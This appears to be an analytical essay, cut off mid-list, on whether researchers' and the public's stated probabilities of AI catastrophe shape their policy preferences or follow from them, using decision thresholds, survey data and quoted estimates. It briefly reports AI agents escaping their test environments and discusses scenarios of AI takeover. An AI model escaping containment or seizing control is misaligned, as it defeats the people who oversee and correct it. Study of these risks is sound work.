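# Do stated AI catastrophe probabilities follow from policy preferences or inform them?

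## What the stated probabilities are and why their origin is disputed

Interviewers and survey teams often ask AI researchers, executives and forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People in the field call the answer p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The answers in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from 99.99% to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The first is from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the second is from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks.

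People who give high numbers tend to want AI slowed or regulated, and people who give low ones tend not to. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, sees a high risk and thinks AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that he sees the fear "becoming a panic", and he has attacked proposals for regulation. The pattern is loose, though, since Elon Musk has put the risk at around 20% and runs a company that builds the technology.

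### Public statements from the autumn of 2026

The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

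Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", and some critics conclude that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy at all.

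Christiano went further in November at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series Hinton organises in Toronto. He opened with the claim he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but thought a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A week later, he told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

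LeCun, by contrast, said in October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Marcus does not fit the usual pattern well, because he does not favor fast development. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

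### The event, the date and the assumed policy

These statements look like answers to one question, and they are not. Part of the spread comes from what each person was estimating.

Stated probabilities commonly refer to one of three events. Extinction means every human dies. Loss of control, or takeover, means AI systems run the world and people cannot stop them. In Christiano's version, the systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he also counts a takeover without deaths, because it would end human self-determination. Organisers of forecasting tournaments often use a third event, the death of at least 10% of all people within a few years, which has the advantage that the deaths could be counted.

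A consistent person cannot give extinction a higher probability than the death of 10% of people, because extinction would include it. The probability of an AI takeover could be higher or lower than that of mass death, since AI systems could seize control and leave most people alive, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could kill a billion people while humans stayed in charge. Some questions combine two events. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2024 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that Alexander (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Someone who answers 10% to that question could give a much lower figure for extinction alone. Other statements name no definite event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's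 extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. Fortune's headline attaches LeCun's "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the interview he was referring to a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

The period an estimate covers matters as much. Christiano's 10% covers one year and Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a decade, while 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year. So two figures that look similar could differ by a factor of ten in yearly risk. The gap may be smaller than that, since Hubinger gave only a lower bound, Christiano was estimating takeover and not the death of everyone, and neither said that the risk was constant.

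Stated probabilities also depend on the policy that the speaker assumes. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is a conditional forecast, which applies only if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true risk is lower because he hopes governments will slow development sharply, though he thinks it would still be "exceptionally high" if they did. His 10% estimate for the coming year does not assume maximum speed, and he would give a significantly higher figure for a full-speed race without precautions.

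An unconditional number therefore has a political forecast folded into it. Suppose two people agree that the risk of takeover is 50% if companies race and 10% if governments slow them down. One expects a slowdown with 80% probability and the other with 20%. The overall risk is then

- for the first person, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%;
- for the second, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The two people who state probabilities of 18% and 42% hold the same opinion about AI but disagree about what politicians will do. Both think a slowdown would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, so they have the same reason to want one. Anyone who inferred their policy views from their stated probabilities would wrongly conclude that they disagree about policy.

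### Accusations of motive

Differences in the question do not explain all of the disagreement. LeCun and Hubinger were both talking about human extinction, and they plainly disagree. When estimates conflict like this, people often argue about the person who gave the number instead of the number itself.

The suspicion that high probability estimates serve an interest predates the uproar of September 2026. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for instance by backing rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political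 ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture" again when Amodei published a plan for federal regulation on 30 November 2026. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to develop the next one. Sacks objected that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that ordinary businesses use, as VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). This objection does not bear on Amodei's probability, because whether audits favour large firms depends on what audits cost, whether he puts the risk at 1% or at 90%. The 2025 charge of fear-mongering does bear on the stated probabilities, because it concerns how Anthropic talks about the danger.

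Other critics see a different benefit. Predictions of disaster "generate press and impress investors", according to the text introducing Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Marcus holds that the effect of a decade of doom talk has been to make the leading companies richer and more powerful, but he accepts that at least some of them really believe what they say. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement with a long-standing concern about AI. Yet he calls Amodei "deluded" and describes the talk of extinction as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Sacks has in mind a calculated strategy, whereas LeCun has in mind a sincere error that hurts the industry.

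Alexander's reply to the corporate version of the charge rests mainly on two facts. First, researchers without ties to the big companies are also worried. In a survey of 1,580 people, mostly academics, by Grace and colleagues, more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Second, the company leaders who now give warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. Coxon's case also supports this reply, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is good evidence that the high numbers did not begin as a sales pitch, but weaker evidence against the idea that they express an outlook. A person can hold a conviction for decades, with no money at stake, and still interpret the evidence in light of it.

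In a related complaint reported by Fortune (2025), the tech critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that wealthy donors built the movement from the top down. A writer named Adelstein replies in the same article that the agreement of some rich people "isn't an argument against" the risk. Adelstein's logic is right, because donors can affect how many people hear an argument, but that doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

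The same accusation can be made against people who play down the danger. A company that does so reassures its customers and discourages regulation, and Axios reports that investors are pressing the leading developers to build fast. LeCun runs a young AI company, AMI Labs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed Coxon's warning as part of a "doom loop" while his department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. None of this shows that either man is insincere.

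Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, draws on his own experience to explain low estimates. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks how rational colleagues with shared humanist values can disagree so strongly about existential risk, and he points to the cognitive biases that everyone has. He says he found the risk emotionally hard to face because he had built his career and identity on AI. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying or thinking about money. But Bengio now warns about the risk himself, and a sceptic could say that, as a public campaigner, he still has an identity to protect.

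Almost everyone who states a probability in public has something to gain from it, whether profit, funding, influence or the comfort of having been right. Pointing to a motive therefore does little to separate honest estimates from distorted ones, and it doesn't show which are correct.

### Belief, report and preference

People in this dispute often conflate three things that need not match. A person's *credence* is the degree of belief they actually hold. Their *stated probability* is the number they give when asked. Their *policy preference* is what they want done about AI, such as a pause, regulation or faster development.

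Coxon's resignation post describes a gap between credence and stated probability. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, these companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, which is the reverse of what Sacks alleges. The gap can also be unintentional. According to Axios, "10%" can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and a listener who compares it with the failure rate of an aircraft mistakes it for a measurement. And if Hinton is right that the figures are gut feelings, some people may have no credence precise enough to compare with a number.

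A policy preference can distort a stated probability in at least three ways. *Motivated reasoning* is reaching a sincere belief partly because one wants it to be true or useful, so the preference changes the belief itself. *Strategic reporting* is misreporting one's belief to influence others. *Expressive responding* is answering a survey to show loyalty or feeling rather than to report a belief. Each can raise or lower the stated probability.

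| | Does the person believe the number? | How it could produce a high number | How it could produce a low number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | A campaigner for a pause goes easy on weak arguments for danger | An engineer proud of her work looks harder for flaws in those arguments |
| Strategic reporting | No | A lobbyist who privately thinks 2% says 20% to win support for a law | An executive who privately thinks 20% says 2% to head the law off |
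| Expressive responding | Not necessarily | A voter angry at technology companies ticks the highest box | A voter who dislikes "doomers" ticks the lowest |

Bengio's account of his own reluctance describes motivated reasoning. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering suggests that people report probabilities strategically. LeCun's word "deluded" implies that the belief is sincere, whatever produced it. A remedy for one of these problems can fail for another. For example, paying people for accuracy might make a lobbyist report honestly, but it would do much less to change the number given by someone who already believes it.

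All of these mechanisms start from the preference, but the influence can equally start from the estimate. Christiano, for example, says he wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms because he thinks a takeover could come soon. Or a common cause, such as a general distrust of powerful companies, may shape both. An outsider who hears only "10%" and "pause", or only "not worried at all" and "carry on", cannot tell which explanation is right. The open question is how much of the link between stated probabilities and policy preferences arises because people base their preferences on their estimates, how much because they estimate or report what suits their preferences, and how much because something else shapes both.

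## Ways an estimate and a policy preference can be linked

At least six different processes could produce a link between people's estimates of AI risk and the policies they want:

- People work out how large the risk is and choose a policy accordingly.
- Motivated reasoning bends a sincere estimate towards the policy a person wants.
- Strategic reporting or expressive responding changes the stated number but not the belief.
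- A common cause shapes both the estimate and the preference.
- Selection brings together people whose estimates and preferences match, as when worried people take jobs in AI safety.
- People forecast which policies governments will adopt, and their estimates properly include that forecast.

Several of these can operate in the same person. Researchers can only separate them where they predict different things.

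### From the estimate to the preference

In the simplest case, a person treats a policy like insurance. Suppose the policy costs C, the catastrophe would cause a loss L in the same units, and the person puts the probability of catastrophe without the policy at p. The policy would remove a share r of that risk. The expected cost is then

- pL without the policy;
- C + (1 − r)pL with it.

The person does better with the policy when C + (1 − r)pL < pL. This simplifies to rpL > C, or

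p > C/(rL).

With C = 1, L = 100 and r = 0.2, the threshold is 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects the policy to prevent 2 units of loss at a cost of 1, and supports it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects the policy to prevent only 0.2 units, and opposes it. These two people have the same values and agree about what the policy would do, so they disagree about whether to support it only because their estimates differ.

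If people support a policy only when their estimate of catastrophe is above some threshold, a change in the estimate matters only when it crosses that threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a fall from 6% to 4% would turn a supporter into an opponent, while a fall from 90% to 40% would leave their support unchanged. News about the policy's cost should affect the preference but not the estimate. Someone who revises the probability of catastrophe after learning that a pause would cost less than expected is not reasoning this way.

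Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to public spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. If the money removed only a fifth of the risk, it would justify spending about 1% of GDP.

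The share r can matter as much as the probability. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For such a pause r is negative, so no estimate can justify it, and a higher estimate makes it look worse. Doubts about r can also lead very worried people to criticize a plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes a deal between the US and China to slow AI development. One reader put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the major labs continue roughly as they have, but found the plan unappealing because it did too little to stop researchers from discovering and publishing more efficient algorithms.

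### People who share an estimate and still disagree

People who give the same probability can disagree about a policy because they value the loss differently. Suppose two people both put the risk at 3% and agree that C = 1 and r = 0.2. The policy isn't worth it to someone who values the loss at 100, because the threshold is then 5%, but it is worth it to someone who values the loss at 200, which lowers the threshold to 2.5%.

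The size of L depends heavily on whose losses count. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They contrast this with a longtermist argument, which gives great weight to effects on the far future and would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. If counting future generations raised L from 100 to 10,000, the threshold would drop from 5% to 0.05%, and the person with the 1% estimate would then support the policy too.

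Bostrom, by contrast, counts only existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine could stop ageing. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* points out that this focus is uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism.

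The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay generally grows with the initial risk but is usually less than ten years. So the estimate still affects the preferred policy under these values, but someone who expects a 50% chance of disaster could reasonably oppose a permanent ban.

Attitudes to risk can matter even more. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner builds the AI if

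(1 − p) × W_A > W_0,

where W_A is total welfare with safe AI and W_0 is total welfare without it. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner accepts a risk of about 45% (with future welfare discounted at 3% a year). If it is 1.5, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, and the planner accepts only 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner consider both coefficients to be within the plausible range. Two people who agreed on a 5% risk could therefore make opposite choices.

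The correlation between estimates and policy preferences could be weak even if everyone based their preferences on their estimates, because preferences also depend on what people value and how well they expect the policy to work. A survey that finds a weak correlation hasn't shown that estimates don't matter unless it also measured those two factors.

### The policy a forecaster expects

The p in the threshold formula is the risk without the policy, not the overall number that people usually state in public. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of regulation, and puts the risk at 2% with regulation and 12% without it. The overall estimate is

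0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

Another forecaster accepts both conditional risks but sees only a 20% chance of regulation. That person's estimate is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%.

The threshold should be compared with the probability of catastrophe without regulation, which both forecasters put at 12%. Both think regulation would remove 10 of those 12 percentage points, so r is about 0.83. If the loss from regulation is 5 and the loss from the catastrophe is 100, the threshold is 6%, and both forecasters should support regulation. Comparing the threshold with their totals of 4% and 10% would wrongly suggest that they disagree about it.

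Some forecasters give separate risk estimates for different policy scenarios. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, does the same in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the proposed US–China deal, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions. He and his co-authors think the deal, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening.

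People's expectations about future policy can push the correlation in either direction. If supporters of regulation tend to think it will pass, they will state lower overall probabilities of catastrophe, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. If the strongest supporters do not expect it to pass, their overall probabilities will be higher. Either way, this part of the disagreement should disappear when everyone gives a forecast that assumes the same policy.

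### Preferences that change the belief or the report

If motivated reasoning is at work, changing the proposed remedy will change the estimate even when the evidence stays the same. One form is solution aversion, or doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. An experimenter could test for this by describing the same danger to two groups, then offering one group a remedy it likes and the other a remedy it dislikes. If solution aversion is present, the group offered the remedy it likes should give a higher estimate.

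But an attractive remedy is also more likely to become law, and a forecaster who accounts for that should give a lower estimate. The two effects could cancel out, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the remedy made no difference. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk assuming governments adopt no new policy would avoid this problem.

A policy preference may change the probability a person states without changing the one they believe. The stated probability should then vary with the audience, and paying the person for accuracy should move it closer to what they believe. Their decisions about career and savings should also follow their belief. A motivated reasoner, whose preference has changed the belief itself, would give the same number in private.

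The direction of a strategic misreport is hard to predict. A campaigner who believes the probability is 60% might say 10% because listeners would dismiss the higher number, and the campaigner only needs to persuade them that the risk is large enough to justify the policy. Coxon's claim about worried executives describes this kind of understatement. Expressive responding differs from strategic misreporting because an angry voter may tick the highest box even when nobody else will see the answer, so anonymity wouldn't prevent it, though payment might.

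The audience can also affect what people argue without affecting the number they give. In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris admits that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. The figure felt low to him because his own estimate used to be much higher. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more worried, which pushed him into defending the plan's chances of success. He wasn't lying, but someone who heard only his side of those arguments might have thought him an optimist.

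### A general factor of doom

A trait that shapes both the estimate and the preference would link them even if neither influenced the other. Heninger (2022) suggests one candidate in *Against a General Factor of Doom*. He suspects that many people first settle on how bad a situation feels and then answer every specific question to match. He thinks they should instead answer each question independently and build the overall probability from the answers.

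Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger surveyed 723 climate negotiators and scientists from 153 countries about geoengineering, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Geoengineering means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that they expected the most support from experts who feared severe damage and had lost faith in efforts to cut emissions, but these experts were less supportive.

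This seems to contradict the threshold formula, because a person who expects a greater loss should be more willing to accept a remedy's drawbacks. Heninger's guess would explain it, since experts who felt gloomy about the climate would give gloomy answers about geoengineering too. But the answers could also be well reasoned. An expert who thinks the climate is easy to disturb has good reason to fear tampering with it, and one who has watched governments fail to cut emissions may doubt that they could manage geoengineering safely. Such experts would expect serious harm from both climate change and the remedy.

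General gloom also does not easily explain another result from the same survey. Experts who expected large damage in their home country were more open to geoengineering, as the threshold formula would predict. The results for global and home-country damage may differ because global damage is the same for every respondent, so estimates of it vary only with judgment, while damage at home actually varies by country. Answers about global damage may therefore reflect differences in outlook, while answers about damage at home may reflect differences in circumstances.

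Heninger thinks something similar could be happening in AI safety. He lists nine questions, including how soon someone will develop AI with general human abilities, how hard it is to teach an AI good values, and how hard it is to enforce good rules for AI research. If people's answers to all nine were correlated, that would suggest a general factor of doom. He says he has only a vague impression that they are, and no good evidence.

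Some of the answers should be correlated, but people disagree about which ones. Heninger notes that Christiano seems to expect a *slower* takeoff (the period in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond it) if human-level AI arrives soon, whereas a general factor of doom would link early arrival with a fast takeoff. A cleaner test would check whether people who are pessimistic about AI are also pessimistic about a logically unrelated subject, such as public health.

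Heninger looked at three pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers in each pair didn't seem correlated. This is only weak evidence against his idea, because every pair included a question about when human-level AI would arrive, and the respondents were not the safety researchers he had in mind.

Another problem with using general gloom to explain the pattern in AI is that someone who is gloomy about everything should also doubt that governments can regulate AI well, which is a reason to oppose regulation. The gloomy climate experts were wary of geoengineering, a drastic remedy, whereas people who are gloomy about AI tend to want a drastic remedy. Distrust of powerful new technology fits both cases better, because it is a reason to oppose both geoengineering and fast AI development. It would also explain why high estimates and support for restrictions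 go together without either causing the other.

### Selection

Selection can create a link in a group even if no member's estimate ever influenced their preference, or the reverse. Imagine 400 people, of whom half give a high estimate and half a low one. Within each half, 100 want AI slowed and 100 want it to go faster, so there is no link at all. Now suppose that some of them take jobs in AI:

| | Wants AI slowed | Wants AI faster |
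|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 40 of 100 join, mostly safety groups | 10 of 100 join |
| Low estimate | 10 of 100 join | 40 of 100 join, mostly AI companies |

Among the people who now work in the field, 80% of those with high estimates want AI slowed, compared with 20% of those with low estimates. A survey of the field would therefore show a strong link between estimates and policy preferences, even though there is none among all 400 people.

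Departures can have the same effect. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, the average level of worry among its staff fell slightly without anyone changing their mind.

The link can also be weaker among decision-makers if people who tolerate more risk are more likely to reach those positions. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads who will decide whether to deploy advanced AI have an unusually high tolerance for existential risk, judging by their careers and public appearances. Such people could give a high estimate and still favor deployment. Musk, who has put the risk at around 20% while running an AI company, may be an example, although he could also believe that his company makes the outcome safer.

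If selection explains the link, people should already hold their views when they enter the field, and the link should be weaker in a random sample of the public. If their estimates drift towards their employer's position after they join, motivated reasoning is a more likely cause. Learning from well-informed colleagues could produce the same drift, so a researcher would need to check whether newcomers accept weak arguments as readily as strong ones.

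### Observations that would separate the links

| Link | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate drives the preference | Evidence about the danger changes the preference; news about the policy's cost changes the preference but not the estimate | People's estimates cross their own thresholds and their preferences stay the same |
| The preference drives a sincere estimate | A more attractive remedy raises the estimate, even in private and with money at stake | The estimate doesn't change when only the remedy changes |
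| The preference drives only the report | The number changes with the audience or when accuracy pays | People give the same number everywhere and bet in line with it |
| A common cause drives both | Answers to unrelated questions about danger go together; the link shrinks among people with the same outlook | Evidence that changes the estimate also changes the preference |
| Selection | The link is stronger among AI professionals than in the public, and their views predate their jobs | The link is just as strong in a random sample of the public |
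| The estimate includes the expected policy | People's estimates move closer together when everyone assumes the same policy | People disagree just as much when everyone assumes the same policy |

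## Whether the public's risk estimates follow party, ideology or attitudes to technology

Surveys of the general public avoid one problem with statements by AI professionals, because few respondents chose their jobs based on their views on AI. They also allow comparisons between political parties. American Democrats usually want more government regulation of business than Republicans do, so if that preference strongly shaped how dangerous AI seems, Democrats should see much more danger than Republicans.

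### Party gaps in current US polls

Political scientists at UMass Amherst polled a nationally representative sample of Americans in April 2025. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 56% of respondents thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, with 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans holding that view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* is based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens about regulation and jobs, conducted in February and March 2026. The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question.

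| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make me more productive (Eichen and colleagues) | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity (Eichen and colleagues) | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| The government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen and colleagues) | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| I worry about losing my job or hours to AI (employed people only, Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 50% | 32% | 18 |
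| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |

In a sample with equal numbers from each party, the 7-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, so party accounts for about half a percent of the variation in answers. The 24-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, which accounts for 6% of the variation.

The larger gap on regulation in 2026 doesn't show that the parties have moved apart. With a Republican in the White House, saying "the government has done too little" is partly a criticism of the administration, whereas the 2025 question involved no blame. The gap on jobs may exist because Democrats and Republicans do different kinds of work. Answers to either question are weak evidence of views on catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to take her job and still think human extinction absurd.

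Even the question about humanity's future did not ask for a probability. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% could both reasonably agree that AI threatens humanity. Supporters of the two parties could therefore agree at similar rates even if their probability estimates differed a good deal.

Eichen and colleagues also found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. This doesn't show that politics is irrelevant, because ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that adjusting for one removes much of the other's effect.

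Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a third poll, in which Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it. People who thought the danger far outweighed the drawbacks of regulation would answer this way, but so would people who already favored regulation for other reasons. Change Research did not ask respondents how likely they thought a disaster was.

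### How well perceived risk predicts support for regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each respondent rated whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, also from 1 to 7.

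People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjustment for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. Left-wing and right-wing respondents each differed from the centre by less than 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. So perceived risk predicted support for regulation much better than ideology did. But the ideology score came from three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so it would miss differences between social conservatives and social liberals.

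People at the midpoint of the risk scale supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw mainly opportunity, so support did not rise steadily with perceived risk. If people derived their preferences from their risk estimates, the midpoint group should fall between those who saw mainly opportunity and those who saw mainly risk. Perhaps some respondents ticked the middle of both scales without giving either question much thought.

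The same data give some reason to doubt that distrust of powerful companies shapes both views of AI risk and support for regulation. Among people with similar views of AI risk, those who trusted technology firms were no less supportive of regulation than those who didn't. But if distrust makes AI seem more dangerous, and that makes people want regulation, comparing people with similar views of risk would hide the effect.

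In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The 43% figure is based on only about 90 people, so it could be off by 10 points or more. Still, many optimists evidently want more regulation, perhaps because they think it would help AI turn out well.

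Beliefs about the economy follow party more closely. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help or hurt. The researchers sorted respondents by patterns in their answers and found four groups, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who expect AI to replace workers and harm consumers favor policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation of business or bans on some automated systems. Those who expect workers to benefit prefer retraining and financial help for people who change industries.

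Membership of these groups aligns with existing political preferences, while the party gap on the threat to humanity is small. These findings are compatible because the parties have argued about jobs, unions and corporate power for generations but have no comparable history of arguing about extinction. Voters can apply their old views to AI and employment without politicians telling them to.

### Conservatives who see more risk and want less regulation

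Some older studies seem to show that conservatives see more risk in AI than liberals do but support regulation less. Neither simple direction of influence would easily explain this pattern. Conservatives should want more regulation if risk estimates drove policy preferences, and they should see less risk if dislike of regulation drove their estimates.

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five online studies, two of which tested whether conservatives see more risk in AI. In the first of these, 400 people rated from 0 to 100 how risky it is to rely on AI. A person one standard deviation more socially conservative than another rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier and AI medical diagnosis 0.14 riskier. The difference for AI in general was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. In the second, with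 502 people, the difference was 0.27 for driverless cars and close to zero for music recommendations. Another study measured trust instead of risk, and the last two tested persuasive messages.

Conservatism hardly predicted answers to the general question, which was the closest Castelo and Ward came to asking about catastrophe. They suspect the result was weaker because the question made people think of harmless uses, such as music recommendations. But participants in that study had just read that AI might develop its own goals and hurt humans.

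O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). Conservatives expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but they also supported government regulation less. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit and were more likely to want regulation. Public figures usually show the opposite pattern, with those who expect more benefit from AI wanting less regulation.

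Party differences were milder among local officials. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials in 2022 and 2023. Republicans' support for regulation was about 0.7 points lower than Democrats' on a five-point scale. Republicans were also slightly more pessimistic about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life. The parties did not differ significantly on the other expected effects, including the chance of a war between great powers.

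These studies measured different things in different years.

| Source | Date of data | What people judged | Conservatives or Republicans, compared with the other side | Their support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and Ward | 2021 or earlier | Risk of driverless cars and AI diagnosis | Saw more risk | Not measured |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | 2021 | Benefit to oneself and society | Saw less benefit | Lower |
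| Hatz and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Effects on health, jobs, security and other matters | Slightly more pessimistic on two items | Lower |
| Eichen and colleagues | 2025 | Threat to the future of humanity | Slightly less likely to see a threat | Slightly lower |

The puzzle holds for AI's everyday uses and benefits, at least up to 2023. It disappears in the one poll here that gives party figures for a threat to humanity, where Republicans were slightly lower on both questions. That result is consistent with risk estimates shaping policy preferences or following from them. The earlier data come mostly from before the public had used ChatGPT, and people who distrusted driverless cars in 2021 may not now expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

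Conservatives' views also depended on what the AI was used for. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that they were more favorable than liberals to autonomous weapons and to AI that predicts where crimes will occur. Support for the police and the armed forces might explain this, whereas a general aversion to risk would not.

The rest of the puzzle is compatible with people weighing risks against the drawbacks of regulation. Suppose a liberal supports regulation once the risk exceeds 5%. A conservative weighs the decision the same way but counts the drawbacks as three times as large, because government interference seems worse in itself. The conservative's threshold is therefore 15%. If the liberal puts the risk at 6% and the conservative at 10%, the conservative sees more danger and still opposes regulation.

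Solution aversion could be present too. The same conservative might have said 13% if the remedy were more attractive. A survey that records one answer from each person cannot detect this, because it doesn't show what the person would have said if the remedy were different.

### Attitudes to technology and beliefs about the end of the world

Distrust of technology may predict people's fears better than party does. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four outlooks besides political orientation:

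- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society;
- egalitarianism, the wish for more equality between groups;
- general aversion to risk;
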